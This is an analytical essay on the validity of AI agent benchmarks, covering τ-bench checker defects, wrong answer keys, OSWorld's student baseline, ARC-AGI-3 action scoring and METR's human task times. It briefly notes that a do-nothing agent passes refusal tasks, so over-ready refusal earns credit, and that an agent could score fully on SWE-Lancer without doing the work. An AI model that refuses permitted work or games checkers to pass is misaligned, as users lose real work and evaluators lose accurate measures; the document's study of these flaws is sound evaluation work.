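Zhu and colleagues' 2025 checklist separates two questions that a reference run mixes together. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has outcome validity when the checker's result matches what the agent achieved. A third part covers how benchmark makers report their results.

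The reference solver comes under task validity, along with checking the reference answers and investigating odd results from trial runs. For example, if agents fail easy tasks and pass hard ones, the tasks are probably flawed. A reference solver can't satisfy the items on outcome validity. For benchmarks like τ-bench, one of these items requires the answer key to include every database state that a successful agent could reach. If a customer would be happy with either of two flights, a key that lists only one will wrongly fail agents that book the other.

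Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points.

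An agent that returned only empty responses passed 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%), while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and so passes without reading the policy.

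If one counts the empty agent as the starting point and a perfect score as 1, the GPT-4o agent's normalised score is slightly negative:

$$\frac{35 - 38}{100 - 38} \approx -0.05$$

On some τ-bench tasks, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. The reference solutions for these tasks are right, but the checker scores a justified refusal and silence the same way, and a model that refuses too readily also gets credit. Benchmark developers could publish the do-nothing agent's score alongside the others with little extra work.

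WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a checker that is too lenient. It accepted "45 + 8 minutes", which comes to 53, as the answer to a question about how long a journey takes, although the reference answer was 63 minutes. The reference answer would also have passed, so a reference run would not have revealed the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that text-matching problems inflated agents' performance on WebArena by 5.2%.

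### Planting defects in the checker

Programmers sometimes test their tests by breaking a program on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Junjie Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* applied this idea to benchmark checkers. It planted 21 variants of seven kinds of defect in the checker for τ-bench's retail tasks, the same checker on its airline tasks, and the checker for a small synthetic benchmark. Of the 63 resulting cases, 57 behaved measurably differently from the sound checker.

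Chen then ran eight checks on each one. Three of them score attempts whose correct verdict is already known: the reference solution, attempts that accomplish nothing, and a correct answer with an alternative spelling. The other five test for side effects. For instance, scoring an attempt shouldn't alter the database, and scoring attempts in a different order shouldn't change the verdicts.

| Planted defect | Distinct cases | Check that no other could replace |
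|---|---|---|
| Scoring changes the database for good | 9 | Attempts that accomplish nothing |
| An error during scoring leaves the database changed | 9 | A deliberate error during scoring |
| Scoring alters the record of actions | 9 | None |
| The verdict depends on the order of scoring | 9 | Scoring in a different order |
| Every attempt passes | 9 | Attempts that accomplish nothing |
| The checker ignores the database | 7 | Attempts that accomplish nothing |
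| Required text must match exactly | 5 | An alternative spelling |

The eight checks caught 54 of the 57 distinct cases, or 56 of all 63, and raised no false alarm on the sound checker. The reference solution caught nothing that the other checks missed, while attempts that accomplish nothing caught 15 cases that no other check did. This partly reflects the choice of defects, since none of the seven is a checker that rejects everything, which running the reference solution would catch.

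All three misses involved a checker that hides its own internal errors. In a separate test, none of the checks detected a checker that accepts a required number inside a longer one, such as 50 inside 500. Chen created all the defects, so we can't predict from the 54 out of 57 result how many unknown defects the checks would find elsewhere. An attempt to apply the checks to another benchmark failed because Chen couldn't rebuild the reference solution's final state from that benchmark's logs.

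τ-bench's original checker does have the first defect in the table. It leaves the reference solution's result in the database after it finishes. τ-bench's own runner is unaffected because it records the agent's result first. Chen's software scored each attempt again after the session had ended, so it often graded the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. Correcting this cut the success rate over 4,320 attempts from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4%, and from first place to third among four agents.

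### When the author's answer is wrong

A wrong reference is harder to find in τ-bench than in Terminal-Bench. If a Terminal-Bench author writes a faulty script, the tests will usually reject it. τ-bench creates the expected database by running the reference actions, so a wrong reference passes its own check. Buchanan and colleagues found the same limit when they tried their audit on tasks from other benchmarks. It flagged 12 tasks that people confirmed as faulty, but missed one whose reference answer was wrong.

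Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. The leaderboard also offers a version with only the other 26. Its page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists answer keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that cancel flights the policy doesn't let an agent cancel, and keys that issue compensation when the required conditions aren't met. An agent passes tasks like these only if it breaks the policy in the way the key expects.

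If a correct agent failed all 24 faulty tasks, the maximum score would be 52%, 14 percentage points above the score of the agent that does nothing. The maximum is probably higher, because some of the faults are ambiguous descriptions and an agent can guess what the author meant.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) takes unusual care to avoid wrong answer keys. It has 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records, some from the eighteenth century. A program computes each answer from the source documents and confirms it against the totals printed in the same table. Each task also has a list of plausible wrong answers, such as the figure from the next row, and the checker must reject all of them. AI agents then reread every source page at high resolution, and the researchers reviewed every task. Neither check found a wrong key. After a pilot run, the researchers rechecked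 the keys for the tasks that no agent had solved and again found no errors.

Experts can also get their own problems wrong. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems with answers. Some came from their notes, but more came from changing the details of a calculation in a recent paper and redoing it. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

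OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, though at first it appeared to have missed several more. When the researchers checked with the physicists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched the model's answer. Without that check, the published score would have been lower, and readers would have attributed the difference to the model's limits in physics.

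### Rechecking only the disputed answers

Checking the reference solution when a strong model disagrees with it is an efficient way to find errors, but it finds only the errors that count against the model. If the model makes the same mistake as the reference, it gets the point and nobody rechecks the reference.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and ten of them have wrong reference answers. The model answers seven of those ten questions correctly and makes the same mistake as the reference on the other three.

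| | Questions | First score | After rechecking disputes | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right, model right | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Reference right, model wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference wrong, model right | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Both make the same mistake | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 80 | 77 |

The first score is four points too low. Rechecking the 27 disputed answers adds seven points, which makes the score three points too high. This kind of recheck can never lower a score, because every disputed answer already counts as wrong. To estimate the remaining error, the benchmark's makers could also recheck a random sample of the 73 answers that match the reference, ideally without showing the expert what the model wrote. The sample would have to be fairly large, since a sample of 25 would contain only about one of the three shared mistakes on average.

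The upward bias in TheoPhysEval is probably small. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a model and a physicist would rarely arrive at the same wrong one by chance. They would need a common source of error, such as a misprinted formula in the literature or the AI tools that some of the physicists used to solve their problems. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that left a convention open, and they widened the key to accept the choices they had seen in the models' answers, which could only raise the models' scores. That seems fair to the models, but an equally valid choice that no model made would still count as wrong.

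Shared mistakes are more likely when people and models tend to misread the answer in the same way. One TreasuryQA question asks for a 1945 balance. The correct answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is so faint that it looks like a 6. Sixteen of 30 attempts gave the figure with a 6, and only 11 were right. If the key had contained the same misreading, those 16 would have passed without dispute and the 11 correct attempts would have been marked wrong. This could have happened, because Tambi and colleagues used AI agents both to write the keys and to reread the scans. Three separate calculations from other figures in the table all give the 8, which rules out that mistake here.

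## OSWorld: computer science students as the human baseline

OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary desktop work from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Unlike SWE-bench, it has a human baseline. When it came out in April 2024, computer science students had completed 72.36% of its tasks, and the best model had completed 12.24%. The students' score became the usual standard for human-level computer use, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had passed it. But that model was tested on a repaired version of the original tasks the students had worked on.

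### Starting states and checkers

*OSWorld*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The tasks use eight applications, including Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice office programs, along with system tools such as the terminal. Nine computer science students, who all co-wrote the paper, spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks, mostly from requests and tips in forums, tutorials and how-to videos.

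Many tasks begin partway through someone's work. In one, a user wants recent transactions added to a bookkeeping spreadsheet. A setup file copies the spreadsheet and the receipts onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be reset, and opens the spreadsheet. When the agent stops, the checker compares certain cells in the saved file with a "gold" spreadsheet that the authors filled in. The gold file is the reference solution and, as in τ-bench, the answer key. Other checkers don't need a gold file. If the user wants Amazon's cookies deleted, the checker searches the browser's data for them. On average, the authors spent about an hour on each starting state and two hours on each checker.

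Thirty of the tasks are impossible on purpose, for example because the user asks for a feature that doesn't exist. An agent passes these by declaring that the task can't be done.

Two authors who hadn't worked on a task then tried it, and the team revised unclear instructions and faulty checkers. The team made more fixes during the human study. The paper doesn't report whether students repeated the tasks that changed, so even the original human figure may combine results from different task versions.

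### The student study

Xie and colleagues describe the participants as computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before. The claim about the software is plausible for GIMP or Thunderbird but hard to take literally for Chrome. Xie and colleagues do not report how many students took part, how many attempted each task, what they were paid, or any time limit. They also don't say whether the students could look things up or knew that some tasks were impossible.

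Multiplying each application's success rate by its number of tasks gives whole numbers, which add up to 267 passes out of 369. Each task therefore seems to have one scored result, probably from one student.

| Application | Tasks | Passes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 38 | 80.9% |
| Chrome | 46 | 36 | 78.3% |
| System tools | 24 | 18 | 75.0% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
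| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Several applications | 101 | 74 | 73.3% |
| GIMP | 26 | 19 | 73.1% |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 12 | 70.6% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 29 | 61.7% |
| Thunderbird | 15 | 7 | 46.7% |
| All tasks | 369 | 267 | 72.4% |

Xie and colleagues describe human performance as consistent across types of task, with deviations of less than five percentage points. That holds for their five broad groups, but one group combines Thunderbird with Chrome and VLC, which hides Thunderbird's pass rate, the lowest in the table. That rate comes from only seven passes in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 70%. The same calculation for the whole benchmark gives a margin of about five points either way, though the true margin could be wider if a few students attempted most of the tasks.

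The median OSWorld task took people 112 seconds. The researchers also had people do 100 tasks from WebArena, the website benchmark, under the same conditions. Those took a median of 35 seconds, and people got 88% of them right. On OSWorld, people succeeded on 85% of tasks that took up to a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and 50% of longer ones. From these rates, we can calculate that 58 of the 102 failures were on tasks that took more than three minutes.

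Some of those tasks were surely harder, but the paper sorts tasks by how long people took, so a simple task could land in the slow group because the student doing it got lost in the menus. The times also appear to include failed attempts, unlike METR's task lengths.

### What the failures may contain

The paper doesn't break the 102 failures down by cause. Unfamiliar software probably explains some of them. One Thunderbird task is to set up a single inbox that combines several accounts, and the paper notes that even people have to search for this setting. Someone who used the program every day might already know where it is.

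Xie and colleagues also observed that people often made careless errors in repetitive work such as copying, pasting and editing spreadsheets in bulk, which fits the low rate for Calc. Epoch AI suggests in its review of OSWorld that the students may also have lacked motivation, but this is hard to judge without knowing what they earned.

Some OSWorld instructions have more than one reasonable reading. One is to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and on some slides the box belongs to a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this instruction was too ambiguous to be fair. *OSUniverse* (2025), a paper on another desktop benchmark, objects that a model in OSWorld can't ask questions about such a prompt, as a person could. Nothing in the OSWorld paper suggests that the students could ask questions either, so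 vague wording may have lowered their scores too.

Epoch AI infers from the human score that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks. That doesn't follow, because a student can guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous instruction and pass.

A student could also fail a task they had done correctly because the checker was wrong. In one task, the user wants the first two paragraphs of a document double-spaced. It is correct either to change the spacing of the empty line between them or to leave it alone, but the original checker didn't accept both. Another task asks for a background in VS Code that the built-in options don't provide. OSWorld had marked this task as impossible, but an extension can do it, so a student who used the extension would have failed despite doing what the user wanted.

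The 72.36% figure is roughly the share of tasks that technically educated newcomers completed in one try, as scored by the 2024 checkers. It is not a ceiling, because a more careful person could pass sound tasks that a student failed by mistake. It also doesn't measure expert performance, since Xie and colleagues recruited people who didn't know the software.

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) adds handmade sequences of human actions for all 369 tasks. These sequences provide a standard for agents' efficiency, because an agent may reach the right result with far more steps than necessary. They are closer to reference solutions than to a second human baseline, since they show how a person can do each task but don't measure how often people succeed.

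### Repairs and audits

By July 2025, users had reported about 300 problems with OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes two months of repairs by a team of about ten. Websites had changed their layout or started blocking automated visitors, some programs loaded too slowly for the setup to work, and many checkers rejected valid answers. The repaired checker for documents can give partial credit, and others now ignore harmless differences in colour or formatting.

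XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI says the release updated most of the instructions as well as the checkers, and that about another 10% of the instructions have changed since then. Either way, scores from different months may come from different versions of the test.

Epoch AI's review came after the July 2025 repairs. One reviewer examined every task and the other rechecked a random sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks still had errors serious enough to make them invalid. One gold answer gives a median price of 24.93 where the reviewers calculated 25.27. A car-rental task asks for the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its checker also requires noon on both days. In a task about a spreadsheet that is zoomed in too far, the checker accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable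 10%. (Zhu and colleagues also assessed OSWorld with the checklist described in the previous section.)

If all of these errors caused correct work to fail, the ceiling would be about 90%. It is probably somewhat higher, because some faults, like the one in the zoom task, let incorrect work pass. About 10% of the tasks, perhaps including some of the faulty ones, depend on live websites, so the ceiling can change even if nobody edits the benchmark.

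The review also found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and scripts. A newcomer would probably fill a column of blank cells by hand, while a model can do it with a few lines of Python. Scripting is a legitimate way to do the work, but a model that outscores the students this way isn't necessarily better at using a mouse and menus.

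### Have models passed the human figure?

XLANG Lab did not measure people again for OSWorld-Verified. In its announcement, it took the human score of about 72% from "our original study" and reported that the best system, at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. That percentage divides the system's score on the repaired tasks by the human score on the old ones. The project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, still lists the human score as 72.36%, and there appears to have been no retest since.

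OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* makes the same kind of comparison, reporting 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The Next Web (2026) covered the release on 5 March 2026. GPT-5.4 may not have been the first model to exceed the human score, since Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a third-party list, puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%.

A lead of 2.6 points is too small to support the claim. On 369 tasks, 75.0% is about 277 passes, only ten more than the students. The lead would disappear if the repaired instructions and checkers turned ten of the students' 102 failures into passes and none of their passes into failures. Many evaluators also leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account. The students' rate on the other 361 tasks, before any repairs, could be anywhere from 71.7% to 74.0%, depending on how many of those eight they passed.

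Later scores are harder to dismiss. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper on the benchmark's successor, reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, based on a single run. A system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent had the highest score on the full leaderboard, at 90.2%.

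| System | Score | Reported | Student failures that would have to become passes for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | March 2026 | about 10 of 102 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | June 2026 | about 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August 2026 | about 50 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | August 2026 | about 66 |

The students would tie with Claude Fable 5 only if almost half of their failures came from faults that XLANG Lab has since repaired. Users reported enough problems to make that possible, but many of those problems arose when websites changed after 2024, so they wouldn't have affected the students. The best systems have probably passed these students, who were new to the software. It is still unknown how those systems compare with people who know the software.

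A retest of the whole benchmark would probably take only a few dozen hours of work for one pass, since the median time per task is about two minutes. Having several people attempt each task, including some who use the programs regularly, would take more work but would help distinguish faulty tasks from ordinary human mistakes.

### OSWorld 2.0

The new benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to follow a written policy, match receipts with bank records, and react to an email that arrives while it is working. The researchers host their own copies of the websites, so the sites don't change unexpectedly. The agent can ask a simulated user for missing information, which partly addresses the objection in *OSUniverse*.

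The human data have also changed. Two annotators completed and timed each task, and the median time was about 1.6 hours, 48 times the original median. These attempts were also part of the quality control, and the team revised or removed any task the annotators found infeasible or ambiguous. Human completion is therefore a requirement for every remaining task, like a passing reference solution, and the main results don't report a human success rate alongside the models' scores.

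Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. That result is already out of date, because AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), another third-party list, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% by September.

The time a task takes people is only a partial guide to how hard it is for a model. *OSWorld 2.0* compares human completion time with task difficulty for five models. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, 11.1% were easy for the models and 44.4% were hard. For example, one booking site has a pop-up advertisement that drifts across the screen. A person closes it almost without thinking, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

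## ARC-AGI-3: counting the actions of first-time human players

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In addition to success, the benchmark measures how efficiently people learn, by counting the actions they take in a game they have never seen. Its human reference is the number of actions that the median successful player needed. OSWorld's human figure, by contrast, is a success rate, so a student who finished a task in ten minutes counts the same as one who finished in thirty seconds.

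### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private games for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels, which get harder. Players can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell, and nothing moves until they act. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge helps as little as possible.

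Nobody tells players what the controls do or how to win, so they have to find out by trying things. In the game bp35, for example, the left key moves the player's piece unless a solid block is in the way, the piece can rise when gravity points up, and clicking a green support removes it. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) count 320 such rules that players need in the 25 public games, about 13 per game. They also recorded 64 paid online participants thinking aloud as they played. One thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea. The study's 144 successful runs took about 950 actions on average.

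### The people who tested the games

ARC Prize set its human reference by having members of the public play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. It didn't select them for any skill or tell them the test had to do with AI. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game the participant finished. Staff prompted people to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. Participants had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. ARC Prize already had data from people playing early versions online, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that the organisation couldn't be sure those were first attempts.

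The technical report gives totals of 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. ARC Prize planned for ten people to try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them independently finished every level. If fewer than two did, the game's developer watched the replays to see where people got stuck, then revised the game.

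A session on a game counted as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions. ARC Prize also excluded a few participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, which it attributed to a misunderstanding of the incentives. But skipping hard games is a sensible way to collect $5 bonuses in a fixed 90 minutes. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, had made the same objection to the previous benchmark's pay scheme. Participants got through about nine games per session, but only six attempts per person were recorded. People probably gave up on some of the missing games within 30 actions, and leaving those out makes the completion rates look higher.

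### What "100% solvable" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. With about nine games per session, no participant came close to playing all 135. The published results for the public games show how much completion rates vary:

| Public game | Plays | Finished every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
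| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 (42%) |

In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The many plays of lp85 don't explain the low overall completion rate, since weighting every game equally still gives an average of only 45%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the technical report's conclusion that people "reliably solve" the games.

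Requiring only two of ten people to finish a game is also a low bar. If each person had a 10% chance of finishing, at least two of the ten would still finish about 26% of the time. Some very hard games may therefore have passed by chance, especially since developers could revise a rejected game and test it again.

ARC Prize's earlier human scores also need care, because they were measured in different ways. The LessWrong post traces the 98% human score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles, to one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Online crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed a human score of 100% because at least two people had at least partly solved each task. Nine or ten people tried each semi-private task, and on average about 4.8 of them solved it, which puts the average person's score at 53% or lower. Comparing the 98% with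 the 100% would make ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier for people than ARC-AGI-1, although it was harder.

### From action counts to a score

ARC-AGI-3's score depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as whether it completes levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the human reference for each level at the median action count among the first-time players who completed it. If the number of finishers is even, the reference is the higher of the two middle counts. With four or five finishers, it is the third-lowest count.

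If the reference player took h actions and the model took a, the level score S is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores 0. A model's reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, but restarting a level does, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. The formula here follows *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for these games, which takes it from the official scoring program. The technical report's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the report's text gives 115% as the maximum.

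Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a model that completes the first k of a game's n levels, the game score E is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1S_1+2S_2+\dots+kS_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

In a six-level game, the last level makes up 6/21 of the score (29%) and the first 1/21 (5%). A model that completes only the first five levels can score at most 15/21 (71%), however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

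If the reference player took 50 actions on a level and a model took 100, the model scores (50/100)² = 25%. If the reference were instead a median player who needed 80 actions, the model would score (80/100)² = 64%.

ARC Prize made this kind of change in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the reference at launch was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize replaced it with the median and raised the cap on a level from 100% to 115%. Here is the effect on an invented level that five people finished:

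| Player | Actions | Launch rule (reference 50) | April rule (reference 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 40 | 100% | 115% |
| Second | 50 | 100% | 115% |
| Median | 80 | 39% | 100% |
| Fourth | 95 | 28% | 71% |
| Slowest | 150 | 11% | 28% |
| Model | 100 | 25% | 64% |

ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised human and model scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that on a level with two or three finishers, the second-best player is also the median under ARC Prize's definition. Such levels tend to come late in a game, where the weights are largest.

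### What 100%, under 1% and an average person look like

A score of 100% means that the model completed every level and, on balance, needed no more actions than the reference players. ARC Prize describes this score as matching or beating the median on every level, which has not been strictly true since the cap on level scores rose to 115%. In a six-level game, a model that scores 115% on each of the first five levels can take 26% more actions than the reference on the last one and still score 100%.

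The launch comparison of 100% for people with "below 1%" for models used two different measures. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people had solved, while the model figure was an efficiency score. A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, with twice the reference number of actions, scores 1.2% on that game. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the technical report's launch results, 0.50%, which it could have reached by completing only the first level of 23 of the 55 semi-private games at that pace. The gap between people and models was still real, because completing a single game at the reference pace would have added 1.8 points.

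OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, based on the official logs of the public games. The LessWrong user momom2 estimated 40–80% for an average person from the graphs in the technical report. The published completion data make a figure near the top of that range unlikely. Five of the public games had exactly ten players, and ARC Prize lists how far each player got. On those five games, unfinished levels limit the average score to 67%, before any deduction for slow play.

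Even among people who finish a level, the mean score is below 100% if their action counts vary widely. The five invented players above have a mean score of 86% under the April rule, because the slow ones lose more from squaring than the fast ones can gain under the cap.

### Disputes about the formula

momom2 called the contrast between people and models "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. The post objects that the reference is noisy, that squaring and the heavy weights on late levels push down any performance below the human reference, and that the cap hides performance above it. It calls the result close to a binary measure of whether a model matches the best human.

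ARC Prize explains these choices in the technical report. Squaring separates near-human play more clearly from trial and error, since a model that took twice as many actions as the reference would otherwise still get half marks. Early levels count for less because a model can sometimes pass them by chance. The cap keeps one lucky shortcut, such as finishing a 20-action level in two, from dominating a game's score.

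The noise objection is stronger. ARC Prize partly conceded it in April, when it explained that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from achieving the minimum action count. Using the median reduces the influence of one exceptional run but can't make up for a small sample. Only two of 12 players finished sp80, so the reference for its last level, which accounts for 29% of the game's score, is the slower of two runs. ARC Prize calls the reference "typical proficient human performance", but on a level like this it describes the top sixth of the players.

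The claim that the score is nearly binary has held up less well, since models have since scored 30%, 63% and 79%.

ARC Prize's action count is meant to measure how much experience a player needs before understanding a game, and it does penalise blind searching. But the human participants were timed and paid for finishing games, with no bonus for using few actions, and pressing keys to see what happens is a quick way for a person to learn. A model can reason at length before each move without losing points, so some of its advantage in action count may come from having more time to think.

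### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The scores of frontier models barely moved in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Then they rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
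| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November figures appear in two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Systems built for ARC Prize's competition also improved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 72.56%.

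The two setups differ mainly in what they keep in the model's context. In July, OpenAI complained that the official scaffold kept a model's past moves and short notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

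In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both its standard scaffold and a "Provider Adapter", which uses the provider's own memory features.

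ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% when it used the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best standard result of 62.7%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed the two setups.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of this lead doesn't show up in the score, which is capped. On a level with a reference of 80 actions, a model that takes 74 gets the same 115% as one that takes 20. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game.

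### Which setup is fairer to people?

ARC Prize's testing policy is to give people and models the same procedure, so that neither has extra information. The adapter comes closer to that than the standard setup does in how it handles memory. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, but under the standard setup they would have to write a note after each move and then forget everything else. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a way to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future general AI should be able to cope with it. The standard setup is therefore useful for ranking models, but less useful for comparing them with people.

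Neither setup exactly matches the conditions at the testing centre. The participants saw coloured pictures and had no scratch pad, while the models receive each frame as text and can keep written notes. In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code and wrote its own maze solver for tu93. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The games differ too, since the 48% estimate for an average tester comes from the public games and the scores in the table above come from the semi-private ones. According to the technical report, the public games are easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report's description. If the report is right, an average person would probably score below 48% on the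 semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% would then beat an average tester's score even on the standard setup, though it is still well short of the 100% that ARC Prize uses as the human mark.

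## METR's time horizon: hours worked by paid professionals

METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. This unit suits almost any task, whereas ARC-AGI-3's action counts mean little outside its games. Kwa and colleagues could therefore put GPT-2 (2019), with a time horizon of about two seconds, on the same scale as o3 (2025), with a horizon of about 110 minutes. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

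METR measures models on a scale based on how long tasks take humans, so an error in those times changes every model's result, whereas an error in OSWorld's human score changes only the baseline that models are compared with.

### Who did the tasks

The 2025 study uses more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The tasks come from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Length | Who attempted them | How METR set the length |
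|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Times of successful attempts |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Hired professionals | Times of successful attempts, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Hired professionals | Fixed in advance |

The shortest tasks are single decisions, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. For the longer ones, METR hired people who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of experience on average. They used the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating.

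About 62% of HCAST attempts succeeded (286 of about 460). Elsewhere the study reports 286 successes in 558 attempts for HCAST and RE-Bench combined (51%), and it doesn't explain the difference.

RE-Bench baseliners all had the same eight hours, so the benchmark needs a passing score as well as a task length. Kwa and colleagues set the passing score at the average for people who worked seven to nine hours, which means a model can succeed with a score that some of those people did not reach. RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which METR barred on HCAST, so their scores may be higher than people would reach without them.

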